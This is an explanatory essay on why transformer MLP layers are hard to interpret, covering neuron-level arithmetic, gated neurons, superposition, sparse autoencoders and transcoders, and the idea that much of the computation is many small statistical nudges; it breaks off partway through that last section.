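# Why MLP layers in language models are hard to interpret, and whether their computation is mostly small machine biases

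## What an MLP layer computes and what would count as explaining it

A multilayer perceptron (MLP) layer is one of the two main kinds of layer in a transformer, the type of neural network behind most current large language models. The other kind, the attention layer, moves information between positions in a text, and the MLP layer processes the result at each position separately. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that studies how trained networks produce their outputs. By 2021, its researchers could explain parts of the attention layers in small models but had made little progress with MLP layers. An MLP layer multiplies a vector by a matrix, applies a fixed function to each entry and multiplies the result by a second matrix. This arithmetic is simple, but it is hard to explain what the layer computes with it.

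### From tokens to a prediction

A language model receives text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, often of about 50,000 entries. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. In GPT-3, a 2020 model from OpenAI that makes a convenient example, this list has 12,288 entries. The vector is the start of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position from which every layer reads and to which it adds its output. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write one block of a transformer as two additions:

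x′ = x + Attention(x)

x″ = x′ + MLP(x′)

At any depth, then, the stream is the original token vector plus everything that the layers so far have added. (Real models also rescale the stream before each layer reads it, a step that equations of this kind usually leave out.)

After the last block, the model multiplies the stream by one more matrix, the unembedding, to get a score called a logit for every token in the vocabulary. It turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Training lowers the loss, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The loss on a single token is 0.69 nats if the model gave the right token a probability of 0.5, and about 3 nats if it gave it 0.05.

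Most of a language model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, are in its MLP layers. Sanderson (2024) counts them for GPT-3 in *How might LLMs store facts*. The first matrix of each MLP layer has 49,152 rows, four times the width of the stream, and each row has 12,288 entries, for a total of about 604 million parameters. The second matrix has the same dimensions swapped, so a layer holds about 1.2 billion parameters, and the 96 layers hold about 116 billion, or two thirds of the model's 175 billion. This share does not depend on the model's size. If the stream has width d, the two MLP matrices hold 8d² parameters, while the four matrices of a standard attention layer hold 4d².

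### The layer as a sum over neurons

In its original form an MLP layer computes

MLP(x) = W₂ ReLU(W₁x + b) + c

where x is the residual stream at one position, b and c are vectors of learned constants, and ReLU is the function that turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive numbers alone. Many models have used GELU instead, a smoother curve of nearly the same shape. The formula is easier to understand if one takes the first matrix row by row and the second column by column. With uᵢ for the rows of W₁ and wᵢ for the columns of W₂, it becomes

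MLP(x) = Σᵢ ReLU(uᵢ · x + bᵢ) wᵢ + c

Each term in the sum is one neuron. The dot product uᵢ · x measures how far the stream points in the direction uᵢ, and the constant bᵢ sets a threshold. The ReLU's output is the neuron's activation, and the neuron fires when its activation is above zero. It then adds wᵢ, multiplied by the activation, to the stream. Researchers therefore say that a neuron reads one direction and writes another. After training, wᵢ is the same in every context, and only the activation varies.

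Sanderson illustrates this with an imaginary neuron for the fact that Michael Jordan plays basketball. Suppose the stream has perpendicular directions for the first name Michael and the surname Jordan, and a third direction for basketball, and that its dot product with a name direction is 1 when that name is present and 0 when it is absent. The neuron takes the stream's dot product with the sum of the Michael and Jordan directions, adds a bias of −1, applies a ReLU, and adds the basketball direction to the stream, scaled by the result. At the token "Jordan" in "Michael Jordan", the dot product is 2, provided that an attention layer has already brought the first name over from the previous token. The bias lowers this to 1 and the ReLU leaves it unchanged, so the neuron adds one basketball vector. For Michael Phelps or Alexis Jordan, the value after the bias is 0, and for a name with neither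 part it is −1, which the ReLU turns into 0. The neuron adds nothing in these cases, so it acts as a logical AND. Its output vector could also include directions for the Chicago Bulls or the number 23, which it would then add along with basketball.

Without the bias and the ReLU, the neuron would add half as much "basketball" for Michael Phelps as for Michael Jordan. Choosing different directions would not fix this, as a team at Google DeepMind has shown. If f is any linear function and a full name is represented as the sum of its first and last names, then f(Michael Jordan) + f(Tim Duncan) = f(Michael Duncan) + f(Tim Jordan). Both names on the left belong to basketball players, and if they both score high, at least one of the invented names on the right must score high too. Separating the real names from the invented ones therefore requires a nonlinear step. The same team tested whether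 a real model looks up athletes' sports through a set of neurons that each perform such an AND independently, and concluded that it does not. The Michael Jordan neuron is an example of what a neuron can compute, and nobody has claimed to find it in a model.

Most of the open models that researchers now study, among them Llama, Qwen and OLMo, use a gated version of the layer called SwiGLU. Here each neuron has two reading vectors, a gate g and an input u:

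MLP(x) = Σᵢ SiLU(gᵢ · x) (uᵢ · x) wᵢ

SiLU, which also goes by the name Swish, is the function z / (1 + e⁻ᶻ). It is close to z when z is large and positive and close to zero when z is large and negative. In between it dips a little below zero, to about −0.28 at the lowest. A few values show what this does to a neuron:

| g · x | u · x | Activation | Effect on the stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1.76 | pushes along w |
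| 2 | −1 | −1.76 | pushes against w |
| −1 | 1 | −0.27 | pushes weakly against w |
| −1 | −1 | 0.27 | pushes weakly along w |
| −8 | 1 | −0.003 | almost none |

When its gate is open, a gated neuron can add or subtract its output vector, depending on the sign of u · x, while a ReLU neuron can only add its output vector. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, call a neuron a "context-gated steering vector". Steering vectors are fixed vectors that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behavior.

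The weak pushes in the third and fourth rows can matter, though researchers have often treated SiLU and GELU as if they were ReLU. In *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, Gerstner and Schütze (2025) found a neuron in the last layer of OLMo-7B that mostly removes the direction for "again" from the stream. But when "again" is a plausible next word and already weakly present, the gate value is slightly negative, which flips the sign of the push, so the neuron strengthens "again".

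They also found that in most neurons the gate and input vectors are close to perpendicular, so these neurons read two distinct directions. Sometimes both directions help detect a single concept, which Gerstner and Schütze call double checking. For example, the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) are perpendicular, but each has a cosine similarity of about 0.7 with (1, 1). A neuron that activates only when the input has a positive component along both vectors responds to a quarter of the plane instead of half.

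Some large models, such as DeepSeek-V3, split the layer into many smaller MLPs, called experts, and send each token through only a few of them. The layer's output is still a sum over neurons, but most of the terms are zero for any given token.

### Why attention came first

The units of an attention layer are its heads. A head computes an attention pattern, a set of weights Aₜₛ for how much position t takes from each position s up to and including itself, and it passes what it takes through matrices that are the same for every text. Its output at position t is

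Σₛ Aₜₛ W_O W_V xₛ

Computing the attention pattern is the only nonlinear step. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) used this to analyze small models in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. One can run the model once, record the attention patterns, and hold them fixed on a second run. In a model with only attention layers, the logits are then a linear function of the tokens, apart from the rescaling, so one can multiply the matrices together. For a one-layer model, the product is a table with a row and a column for each token in the vocabulary. Each entry is the amount by which attending to one token raises or lowers the logit of another.

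In these tables, Elhage and colleagues found, for instance, heads that attend from "in" back to an earlier "keep" and raise the logit of "mind". The tables also explained a type of mistake they often saw. A head stores where to attend separately from what to predict, so a head that supports both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also raise "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind".

The same trick does not explain an MLP layer. A head's matrix W_O W_V is worth studying once because it is the same for every text. For an MLP layer, one could record which ReLU neurons fire at a given token and treat the layer as linear for that token, but the resulting matrix is a sum over only the neurons that fired, so it changes whenever a different set fires. A layer of GPT-3's size has 49,152 neurons, each of which can be on or off.

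Linear methods still work for the weights on either side of the nonlinearity. Multiplying a neuron's output vector by the unembedding gives its direct effect on every logit. Multiplying one component's output vector by a later component's reading vector gives the direct effect of the first on the second, which Elhage and colleagues call a virtual weight. We still have to understand the neurons themselves, and in a deep model each one receives input from thousands of neurons in earlier layers.

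Elhage and colleagues had reasons to expect individual neurons to be interpretable. An activation function acts on each neuron separately, which should encourage a model to give each neuron a distinct function, and an MLP layer has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. But they had trouble forming any hypothesis about most neurons, except for a group about 5% of the way through the model that often responded to clusters of short phrases with similar meanings. They wrote that they had "simply had much less success in understanding MLP layers so far", and called this a major weakness of their work. A third of the model's parameters are outside the MLP layers, but they noted that less than that could be understood without those layers, because many attention heads interact with them. In a February 2023 comment, Chris Olah, a co-author, still named MLP layers as the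 paper's biggest weakness. He was relieved that another group had also found typical neurons uninterpretable. Much of the work on MLP layers has been done since then.

### What an explanation would have to deliver

Researchers can read every parameter of an open model and record every activation. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* (2025) likens this to a perfect map of a person's brain with an electrode for each neuron. Even so, no one can predict from these numbers alone how the model will respond to a new prompt.

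An explanation of a neuron, or any other unit, should at least say what makes it fire. The usual method is to collect the passages that activate it most strongly and look for something they share. But a description that fits the strongest activations may not fit weaker ones, and a gated neuron needs separate descriptions for positive and negative activations. Often the passages seem to have nothing in common. Barez and colleagues call a neuron polysemantic if it activates strongly on two distinct concepts and if intervening on those activations changes the model's behavior with respect to both. By a concept they mean a distinct, reusable unit of information, which need not have a name in any human language. A neuron could therefore respond consistently to something people have no word for, and someone reading its top passages would have trouble telling the pattern from noise.

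Knowing what makes a neuron fire is not enough to tell what it does downstream. Gerstner and Schütze compared the directions that neurons read with the directions they write. In Llama-3.2-3B, only about a quarter of neurons had an output vector clearly similar to one of their reading vectors (a cosine similarity above 0.5), though the share reached about half in some early-middle layers. For the rest, the output has to be described separately. For example, one neuron in OLMo-7B fires when the stream contains predictions such as "today" and "nowadays" but not "these", and it then promotes "these". This looks odd from the firing pattern alone but makes sense given the phrase "these days". Gerstner and Schütze say they picked their examples for being easy to interpret, and all of them come from the last few layers, where a neuron's output acts almost directly on the logits. A neuron in an early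 layer mostly has its effect through other neurons. To find out what it does, researchers ablate it (remove it or replace its output) and measure what changes. The results can be misleading because other components sometimes compensate for the ablated neuron.

A description can sound right on both counts and still be too loose to be useful, so substitution provides a further test. A person or a second language model, given only the description, predicts the neuron's activation on new text. If the predicted activations replace the real ones and the model's loss hardly rises, the description has captured most of what mattered for the model's own predictions. The loss recovered is the share of the lost performance that the predicted activations restore.

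The model's own weights would pass every one of these tests, since they define the layer and so can predict each activation exactly and stand in for it. An explanation therefore has to be short as well as accurate, and even the successful work on attention only partly met this standard. The table for a single head in the one-layer model has about 2.5 billion entries. Elhage and colleagues compared their understanding of that model to understanding a giant linear regression. They fully understood the algorithm, but there was "far too much there for one to hold the model in their head". How much accuracy to give up for brevity is partly a matter of judgment, so people who agree on all the measurements can still disagree about whether a layer has been explained.

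Researchers also differ over which unit to describe. *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) gives three reasons why the field largely stopped interpreting neurons directly: one neuron can mix several meanings, lists of neurons had no stated threshold for inclusion, and interpretations did not carry over from one study to the next. Many researchers turned to features, which they find by training a second network on the model's activations. Features are properties of the input that a model represents, usually as directions in activation space, though the definition is disputed. Neurons have the advantage of being part of the model, so researchers can remove one and observe the effect without a second network. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reported that MLP neurons are as sparse as the features these second networks learn, meaning that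 about as few of them account for a given behavior. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) judges neurons by similar criteria: few of them matter at a time, a short text can describe each one, and the description predicts when it fires.

### Machine bias and other kinds of bias

Some of what an MLP layer does may have no satisfying description. Suppose a neuron raises the logit of "the" by 0.01 after some mixture of punctuation, sentence length and topic that nobody would think to name. One such increase hardly matters, but four hundred of them add up to 4, which multiplies the odds of the token by about 55. "Machine bias" is an informal label, not an established technical term, for the supposed mass of small learned adjustments that improve prediction but match no human concept.

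The word "bias" has other meanings in machine learning. The bias term of a neuron is the constant bᵢ in the equation above, such as the −1 in the Michael Jordan example. It is a minor part of the layer, since some models, including OLMo, omit it, and others could replace it by adding a dimension to the stream that always equals 1. Inductive bias is the tendency of an architecture and a training method to arrive at some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well. It may help explain why a model would learn machine bias, but it is a property of the learning process, not of any one neuron. Social bias, or prejudice, is unfair treatment of groups of people in what a model writes. Both small nudges and readable neurons could contribute to it, so we can infer little about social bias from machine bias, or the reverse.

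### The question and four answers

The question is whether the computation in MLP layers is mostly made of parts a person could understand, given the right units and tools, or is mostly machine bias. There are four main accounts of why these layers have been hard to interpret, and different accounts could be true of different parts of the same model.

According to the superposition account, a model stores more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. A single neuron then takes part in many features, and researchers need tools such as sparse autoencoders and transcoders to separate them. According to the machine-bias account, there is much less to separate, because the layers mostly add up tiny statistical adjustments that mean nothing to a person. A bleaker view is that no accurate description of an MLP layer is much shorter than its weights, whatever units the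 description uses. The most optimistic account is by Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire. His *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) argues that most neurons were readable all along and that the field, himself included, misread the evidence against this.

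## The view that neurons are tangled because models store more features than they have neurons

Text refers to an enormous number of things, but almost all of them are absent from any given sentence. A passage may concern a French football club, a sorting algorithm or the Book of Job, but rarely two of these at once. An MLP layer has only tens of thousands of neurons. According to the superposition account, it stores more features than it has neurons by having each neuron take part in many features. The parts of the computation could then all be meaningful even though single neurons are unreadable, which would explain how such a model can still be competent. The account also offers some hope, since analysing the layer in the right units, instead of neurons, should make those parts visible.

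### What researchers found in single neurons

The evidence began with image models in 2020, when Olah and colleagues described a neuron in the classifier InceptionV1 that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Other neurons in the network clearly detected one thing, such as a curve at a certain angle. Such neurons seemed to be rare in language models.

In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023), Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues systematically tested whether single neurons or groups of neurons represent properties of text. They trained classifiers to detect a property, such as whether the text was in French, using only k of a layer's neurons. If k = 1 is enough, a single neuron carries the property, at least on the test data, but if accuracy keeps rising with k, several neurons share it. They tested more than 100 properties in seven models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.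 In the early layers, they found neurons that each fired on many unrelated word pairs, so that only a combination of neurons could single out a phrase like "social security". The middle layers had some neurons that seemed to stand for one thing, including one for French.

Even the French neuron's function is not fully clear. In *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* (2023), an online dialogue, Nanda agreed that his team had tested the neuron only on proceedings of the European Parliament, and that the model had several French neurons, some of which mattered far more than others. Another participant suggested that the neuron might do something inexplicable that happens to occur only in French text.

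Also in 2023, OpenAI automated the usual way of interpreting neurons. For each of the 307,200 MLP neurons in the older model GPT-2 XL, GPT-4 read passages that activated the neuron and wrote a short explanation. GPT-4 then used only the explanation to predict the neuron's activation on other text. The score measured how well the predictions tracked the real activations, with 1 for a perfect match. Just over 1,000 explanations scored at least 0.8, and most scored poorly. A low score could mean that a neuron had no simple description or that GPT-4 had failed to find it. Many researchers concluded that the neurons had no simple description, which Cammarata, a co-author, now considers a mistake.

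A coherent set of top passages is also weak evidence. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a 2026 survey by Shi, Li and colleagues, describes a 2021 experiment in which Bolukbasi and colleagues picked random directions in a model's activation space and collected the passages that activated each one most. They saw coherent patterns about as often as they did for real neurons.

### Three features in two dimensions

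Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that training can make a network pack features together. Their network receives a list of n feature values x, compresses it into a shorter list h of m numbers, and tries to restore the original:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each column of W is the direction that stores one feature. To read a feature back, the network takes the dot product of h with the same direction, adds a bias and applies a ReLU. Training minimizes the squared error, with more weight on features the researchers marked as important. Each feature is zero with some fixed probability and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1.

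With five features and two dimensions, the network kept more features when they were rarer. When all of them were always present, it gave the two most important ones perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five and arranged them as a pentagon. A version without the ReLU kept only the two most important features, however rare the features were.

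Triangles also appeared in these experiments, and they are simple enough to work through by hand. Take three directions of length 1 at angles of 120 degrees:

w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), w₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

The dot product of any two of the three directions is −0.5. Suppose that only feature 1 is present, with a value of 1, and that the biases are zero. Then h = w₁, and its dot products with these directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. After the ReLU, they are 1, 0 and 0. The network has recovered three features from two dimensions without error.

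Suppose features 1 and 2 are both present with a value of 1. Then h = w₁ + w₂, and the dot products are 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 for each of them and −1 for feature 3. After the ReLU, the network outputs 0.5 for both features and correctly outputs 0 for feature 3. If feature 2 instead has a value of 0.4, the network outputs 0.8 for feature 1 and 0 for feature 2, because 0.4 − 0.5 is negative. If all three features are present with a value of 1, their directions sum to zero, so no method can tell from h whether all three features are present or none are.

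The triangle is worthwhile if features are rarely present together. Suppose each feature is present with probability p, independently of the others, and always has a value of 1. An alternative is to give two features perpendicular directions and always report the third as absent. This is wrong by 1 whenever the third feature is present, so its average squared error is p. The triangle is wrong only when two or more features are present. Exactly two are present with probability 3p²(1 − p), giving a squared error of 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5. All three are present with probability p³, giving a squared error of 3. The triangle's average squared error is therefore 1.5p² + 1.5p³.

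| Probability that a feature is present | Error if the third feature is dropped | Error with the triangle |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.56 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.017 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.00015 |

The triangle is better when p is below about 0.46. For features present 1% of the time, it reduces the error about 66-fold.

The number of directions that are nearly perpendicular to one another grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so in higher dimensions each pair can overlap much less than in the triangle. But the small overlaps add up when many features are present together. Shi and colleagues report that the width required for a fixed linear readout grows roughly with the square of the number of features present at once, but only with the logarithm of the total number of features. Overlap also creates accidental connections between components, called interference weights, which Olah,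 Turner and Conerly (2025) study in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*.

Elhage and colleagues proposed that real networks are "in some sense noisily simulating larger, highly sparse networks". They therefore defined a feature as a property of the input that a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron to. They admitted that this definition was slightly circular, and that it was very unclear how much of the toy model would carry over to real networks.

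One reason to doubt this view is that neurons can be polysemantic even when a layer has enough of them for all its features. Suppose a layer with two neurons stores two features in perpendicular directions, each at 45 degrees to the neuron axes. Both neurons then respond to both features, although the features do not overlap. Lecomte and colleagues (2024) found that several features may also favor the same neuron by chance at the start of training, and that some kinds of training preserve this arrangement even if there are enough neurons for every feature to have its own. According to Shi and colleagues, researchers have not measured how much each of these causes contributes in a trained model. Barez and colleagues describe superposition in large language models as a hypothesis, not an established fact.

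### Storing features and computing with them

The toy model only has to reproduce its input, whereas an MLP layer computes new features from old ones, as in the Michael Jordan example. If each new feature needed its own neuron, a layer of GPT-3's size could compute at most 49,152 of them, however many the residual stream could hold. The superposition account can explain MLP layers as well as the residual stream only if a harder claim is true, namely that layers perform computation in superposition, which means computing more nonlinear functions than they have neurons.

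Hänni and colleagues (2024) showed that this is possible in principle by designing a layer that computes the logical AND of every pair in a large set of inputs. Each neuron works like the Michael Jordan neuron, but it reads a random subset of the inputs instead of just two, and fires when at least two of them are present. Many different pairs can make the same neuron fire, so a later layer detects whether "Michael" and "Jordan" are both present by averaging all the neurons that read both. These neurons all fire when both names are present, but if one is missing, each fires only when some other input completes a pair, which is unusual if few inputs are present at a time.

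The proof applies to extremely large layers, so we can infer little from it about layers of realistic size. One of its width formulas contains the eighth power of a logarithm, which is about 25 billion for a million inputs.

Networks can also compute far fewer features than they can store. Adler and Shavit (2024) studied networks of fixed depth and precision whose parameters can be set to compute any assignment of pairwise ANDs to outputs. The number of outputs can grow at most roughly with the square of the width, because the parameters have to specify which AND each output computes, whereas the number of features a layer can store grows exponentially with its width. *Compressed Computation* (2025) infers from this gap that models probably face strong pressure to fit their computation into as few neurons as possible.

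None of this shows that training finds such solutions. In 2022, Elhage and colleagues trained a small network to compute the absolute values of more inputs than it had neurons. An absolute value normally takes two ReLU neurons, one for each sign, so the network had to share neurons between inputs. In one arrangement, a neuron raised an output unrelated to the input, and a second neuron lowered it again.

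A later example turned out to be misleading. Braun and colleagues (2025) trained a network with 50 ReLU neurons to compute the ReLU of each of 100 inputs, few of which were nonzero at a time. A simple solution is to handle 50 inputs perfectly and ignore the rest. The inputs ranged from −1 to 1, so ignoring one gives an average squared error of 1/6 when it is nonzero, and the average over all 100 is 0.083. The network's error was lower than this, which suggested that it was computing 100 functions with 50 neurons.

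Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the advantage to a side effect of the design. Braun's team had stored the 100 inputs as random directions in a stream with 1,000 dimensions, and a connection carried the stream past the neurons to the output. The directions overlapped slightly, so each output received small amounts of other inputs. Bhagat and colleagues showed that the task was equivalent to training a plain MLP layer to produce

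yᵢ = ReLU(xᵢ) + Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼ

where the matrix M describes the leakage. They then varied M and left the ReLU part alone. With M set to zero, the network no longer beat 0.083 on sparse inputs. When they took a network that had learned with the leakage and continued its training without it, the advantage disappeared immediately. With random matrices, more leakage meant a lower loss, up to entries with a standard deviation of about 0.03. The neurons' directions also fell mostly within the 50 dimensions where M was strongest. Bhagat and colleagues did not fully work out the mechanism, and Shi and colleagues point out that the curves come from single runs. Still, the network seems to have been using its 50 neurons to fit the leakage.

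In July 2026, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, who had worked on both of these studies, reported a more successful attempt in *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*. They removed the leakage and changed the loss from the square of the error to its fourth power. This gives large errors more weight, so the network is penalized more for ignoring half of the inputs. The network still learned only 50 of the 100 functions with the squared error, but it learned all 100 about equally well with the fourth power. Its loss was then 28 times lower than that of the solution that ignores half of the inputs.

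They could also explain how it worked. Each input activated its own set of five to seven neurons, and each neuron belonged to the sets of 10 to 12 inputs. To test this, they moved the activations from one input's set of neurons to another's. In every pair they tried, the strongest output became that of the second input. The outputs were about 81% of the correct size, according to Shi and colleagues, and this shrinkage limits the damage from overlapping sets.

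Training can produce computation in superposition, but a modest change to the loss determines whether it does. A language model's loss differs from both toy losses, and it is unclear which it resembles more. Comparing the number of neurons with the number of features doesn't show whether a layer computes in superposition either. *The Ball and the Box* (2026) notes that several mechanisms are consistent with a layer having far fewer neurons than features. Finding a computed feature in the activations is also not enough, since Hänni and colleagues proved that suitable random layers make every pairwise AND readable, even though nothing has trained them to use it.

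### Undoing the packing

If a model has packed its features together, a second network might be able to unpack them. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to do this for activations at one place in the model, such as the output of an MLP layer. Researchers first run the model on a large amount of text and record the activation vector h at each token. The SAE then computes

z = ReLU(W_in h + b_in)

ĥ = W_out z + b_out

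Here z is much longer than h. Each entry of z says how strongly one item of the dictionary is present, and the matching column of W_out is that item's direction. Training minimizes

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term makes the reconstruction accurate. The second is the sum of the entries of z, multiplied by a constant λ, and penalizes using many items at once. It uses the sum because a count of the nonzero entries, though more direct, almost never changes when an entry changes slightly, so gradient descent couldn't reduce it. Barez and colleagues also describe fixing the length of each column of W_out at 1. Otherwise the SAE could lower the penalty by making z smaller and the columns longer, without using fewer items. Many newer SAEs drop the penalty and keep only the K largest entries of z, a rule called TopK.

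For the triangle, a successful SAE would have three items, with directions w₁, w₂ and w₃. For a language model, researchers try to name each item from its top passages, as they do with neurons.

An SAE on the output of an MLP layer describes what the layer has written, but not how the layer computed it. A transcoder instead receives the layer's input x and has to predict its output y. Without the biases, the two objectives are

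SAE: ‖y − W_dec TopK(W_enc y)‖²

Transcoder: ‖y − W_out TopK(W_in x)‖²

The SAE reconstructs the layer's output from that same output, while the transcoder must compute it from the layer's input. Each transcoder unit reads from one direction and writes to another, as a neuron does. A transcoder is therefore an MLP layer with many more neurons, of which only a few fire at a time. It is an attempt to build the larger network that the real layer is simulating, according to the superposition account.

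The items may not be the model's own units. If they were, a larger dictionary should keep the features of a smaller one and add those it had missed. In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of different sizes on an MLP layer with 512 neurons. One of the smaller dictionaries had a single item for base64, which writes computer data as a string of letters and digits. A larger one had three: one responded mostly to letters in these strings, one mostly to digits, and one mostly to strings that encoded ordinary text. Researchers call this feature splitting.

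The model may have three base64 features that the small dictionary lumped together. But if larger dictionaries keep dividing items, the number of features depends partly on the dictionary size the researcher chose. The items of a large dictionary may not be basic either. Leask and colleagues (2025) trained a second SAE on the directions of an existing one, and it split an item for Einstein into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

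### Giraffes, or size and furriness

A comment under the 2023 dialogue gives a reason to expect this kind of trouble. The example is a hypothetical model that draws animals on request. Its first thirty layers turn the request into fifty numbers, such as size, furriness and tail length, and the next thirty draw whatever these numbers describe. An SAE on the later layers, trained on requests for many animals, would probably find features for "giraffe" and "elephant", and a larger one might add "fat giraffe". Yet the later layers contain no concept of a giraffe. They draw from the fifty numbers, so suitable values could make them draw a unicorn even if the training data contained none.

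The SAE makes this mistake because its objective penalizes using many items at once. Size and furriness apply to every animal, so an accurate description would use all fifty items, while a single item for "giraffe" incurs a smaller penalty. The commenter thinks good variables for reasoning tend to be the kind SAEs avoid, because they can take any combination of values at the same time. We would then learn from the SAE that the data contain giraffes, but little about how the model draws them.

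Another commenter replied that a language model differs from the animal-drawing model because it can do a huge number of tasks but does roughly one at a time. A complete list of its variables might include the height of an animal, the grammatical mood of a Latin sentence and the politics of an op-ed's author. Almost all of them are irrelevant to any given text, so each variable is rare overall, even if a task uses fifty of them together. The model can therefore reuse the same dimensions for different tasks. The SAE also has limited space, so it might learn fifty items for drawing animals rather than a thousand for individual species, which leaves more space for everything else.

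This is a good argument for superposition because it explains why rare features would be common in a language model. It is a weaker defense of the dictionaries because it relies on a shortage of space, and enlarging the dictionary weakens the pressure that kept the fifty shared items together. The first commenter would expect items to split when that happens.

A related worry is that SAEs only pick up patterns in the text. A third participant in the discussion tested this with Aaron Mueller and David Bau by training SAEs on the MLP layers of Pythia-70M, a small language model, before and after replacing its weights with random numbers. With random weights, the best items responded to single tokens, such as "man", and most fired on more than 10% of tokens with no obvious pattern. The items from the trained model looked much better. So the model's training contributes something that the text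 alone does not. However, the drawing model would also pass this test, because its early layers had to learn what a giraffe is before they could describe one.

### A model with known units

Nobody knows the true features of an ordinary language model, so researchers cannot check a dictionary against them. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) avoided this problem by building a language model with readable neurons. The model has five layers and a residual stream of width 256, and it was trained on short children's stories. Each MLP layer has 8,192 neurons, but a TopK rule lets only eight of them fire at each token.

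To check that the neurons were readable, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini describe 100 of them and then use each description to tell passages that activated the neuron from passages that did not. It was right 87% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On neurons from an ordinary model that had 1,024 neurons per layer and predicted text equally well, it was right 60.5% of the time. The researchers also examined twenty of the sparse neurons by hand, and all had a clear meaning, such as loud noises, verbs of planning or the moral at the end of a story.

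They then trained an SAE and a transcoder on the third layer, and gave each the correct number of items and the correct number active at once. They matched each real neuron to the dictionary item with the most similar output direction. The average cosine similarity was 0.71 for the transcoder and 0.47 for the SAE. Every output of this layer is a sum of eight items from a fixed list, as an SAE assumes. The SAE reconstructed the outputs with an error of 3.8% of their variance, but most of its items were not close to the real ones. This favors transcoders for studying MLP layers, though the transcoder's items were also well short of a perfect match.

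In a second experiment, Korznikov and colleagues used the same layer to create polysemantic neurons on purpose. They trained an ordinary dense layer with 1,024 neurons to imitate the 8,192 sparse ones, using only pairs of inputs and outputs. It reproduced the outputs with an error of 7.8%. They then measured which dense neurons were active when each sparse neuron fired. For each sparse neuron, about 20 dense neurons accounted for 80% of this activity. Conversely, about 150 sparse neurons accounted for 80% of a dense neuron's activity.

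One dense neuron, for example, combined four sparse neurons that promoted parts of the body after "own", verbs after "they", "again" or "in" after "together", and expressions of time after "upon". Anyone who saw only the dense neuron would have struggled to find a common theme. Still, the dense neurons' weights were related to those of the sparse neurons they combined. When the researchers averaged the sparse neurons' weight vectors, weighting each by its contribution to a dense neuron, the result had a typical cosine similarity of 0.60 with the dense neuron's real weights, compared with 0.15 for shuffled neurons.

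Some mixing was inevitable, since 8,192 sparse neurons had to be compressed into 1,024. The more informative results are that each sparse neuron left a concentrated trace and that the dense weights resembled a blend of the originals. So in a network that processes real language, compression can turn readable neurons into ones that look meaningless, while the meaningful parts remain underneath. But the researchers built the sparse network first. Ordinary training has no such network to compress, so the experiment does not show whether ordinary training produces the same kind of layer.

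A comparison from the same study gives some reason to doubt this view. Korznikov and colleagues also trained an ordinary model with 8,192 neurons per layer and no limit on how many could fire. It had eight times as many neurons as the 1,024-neuron model, but its readability score was only 66.7%, against 60.5%, and the confidence intervals overlapped. The larger model may have filled the extra neurons with more features, or a lack of space may not have been the main reason its neurons were hard to read.

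## The view that the computation is mostly many small statistical nudges

Giving an ordinary MLP layer eight times as many neurons made the neurons only slightly easier to interpret. On the machine-bias account, this may be because the layer has few hidden features to separate and mostly makes a huge number of small adjustments to the prediction.

The claim has a weak form and a strong form. According to the weak form, MLP layers contain a great many heuristics, simple local rules such as "after *parce* in a French text, raise the logit of *que*". A person could describe any one of these rules, and although there may be millions, researchers could have other language models describe them. According to the strong form, most of the rules match no human concept, so even a complete and accurate list of them wouldn't help anyone understand the layer.

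### How small nudges add up

Both forms rely on contributions to the logits being additive. Apart from the final rescaling, a token's logit is the sum of one term for every neuron in the model, plus terms for the attention layers and the original token vector. Raising a token's logit by δ multiplies its odds, p/(1 − p), by e^δ.

Suppose that 1,000 neurons each raise the logit of the same token by 0.01. Together they raise it by 10, which multiplies the token's odds by about 22,000 and would increase its probability from 0.01% to about 69%. Removing any one neuron then lowers the odds by about 1%, and if the token is the correct one, the loss rises by only 0.003 nats. Someone who ablated the neurons one at a time would conclude that none of them matters much. Adding up the thousand results would still understate their combined effect, because they sum to about 3 nats, while removing all the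 neurons at once raises the loss by almost 9.

The nudges have this effect only if they push the logit in the same direction. If each one is equally likely to raise or lower it, their combined shift averages zero and is typically 0.01 × √1000, or about 0.3, which changes the odds by a factor of only 1.4. A participant in *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* gave an example of nudges that cancel. In a test where a model must choose between the names John and Mary, some heuristics favor John because the name is more common. Over many prompts such effects average out as noise, but a researcher who studied one pair of prompts would find a great many of them.

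If there are many nudges, a slight tendency in the right direction is enough, and they don't all have to agree. The table assumes that each nudge is 0.01 and independent of the others.

| Number of nudges | Share in the right direction | Average shift in the logit | Typical random variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100% | 10 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 50% | 0 | 0.32 |
| 1,000 | 55% | 1 | 0.31 |
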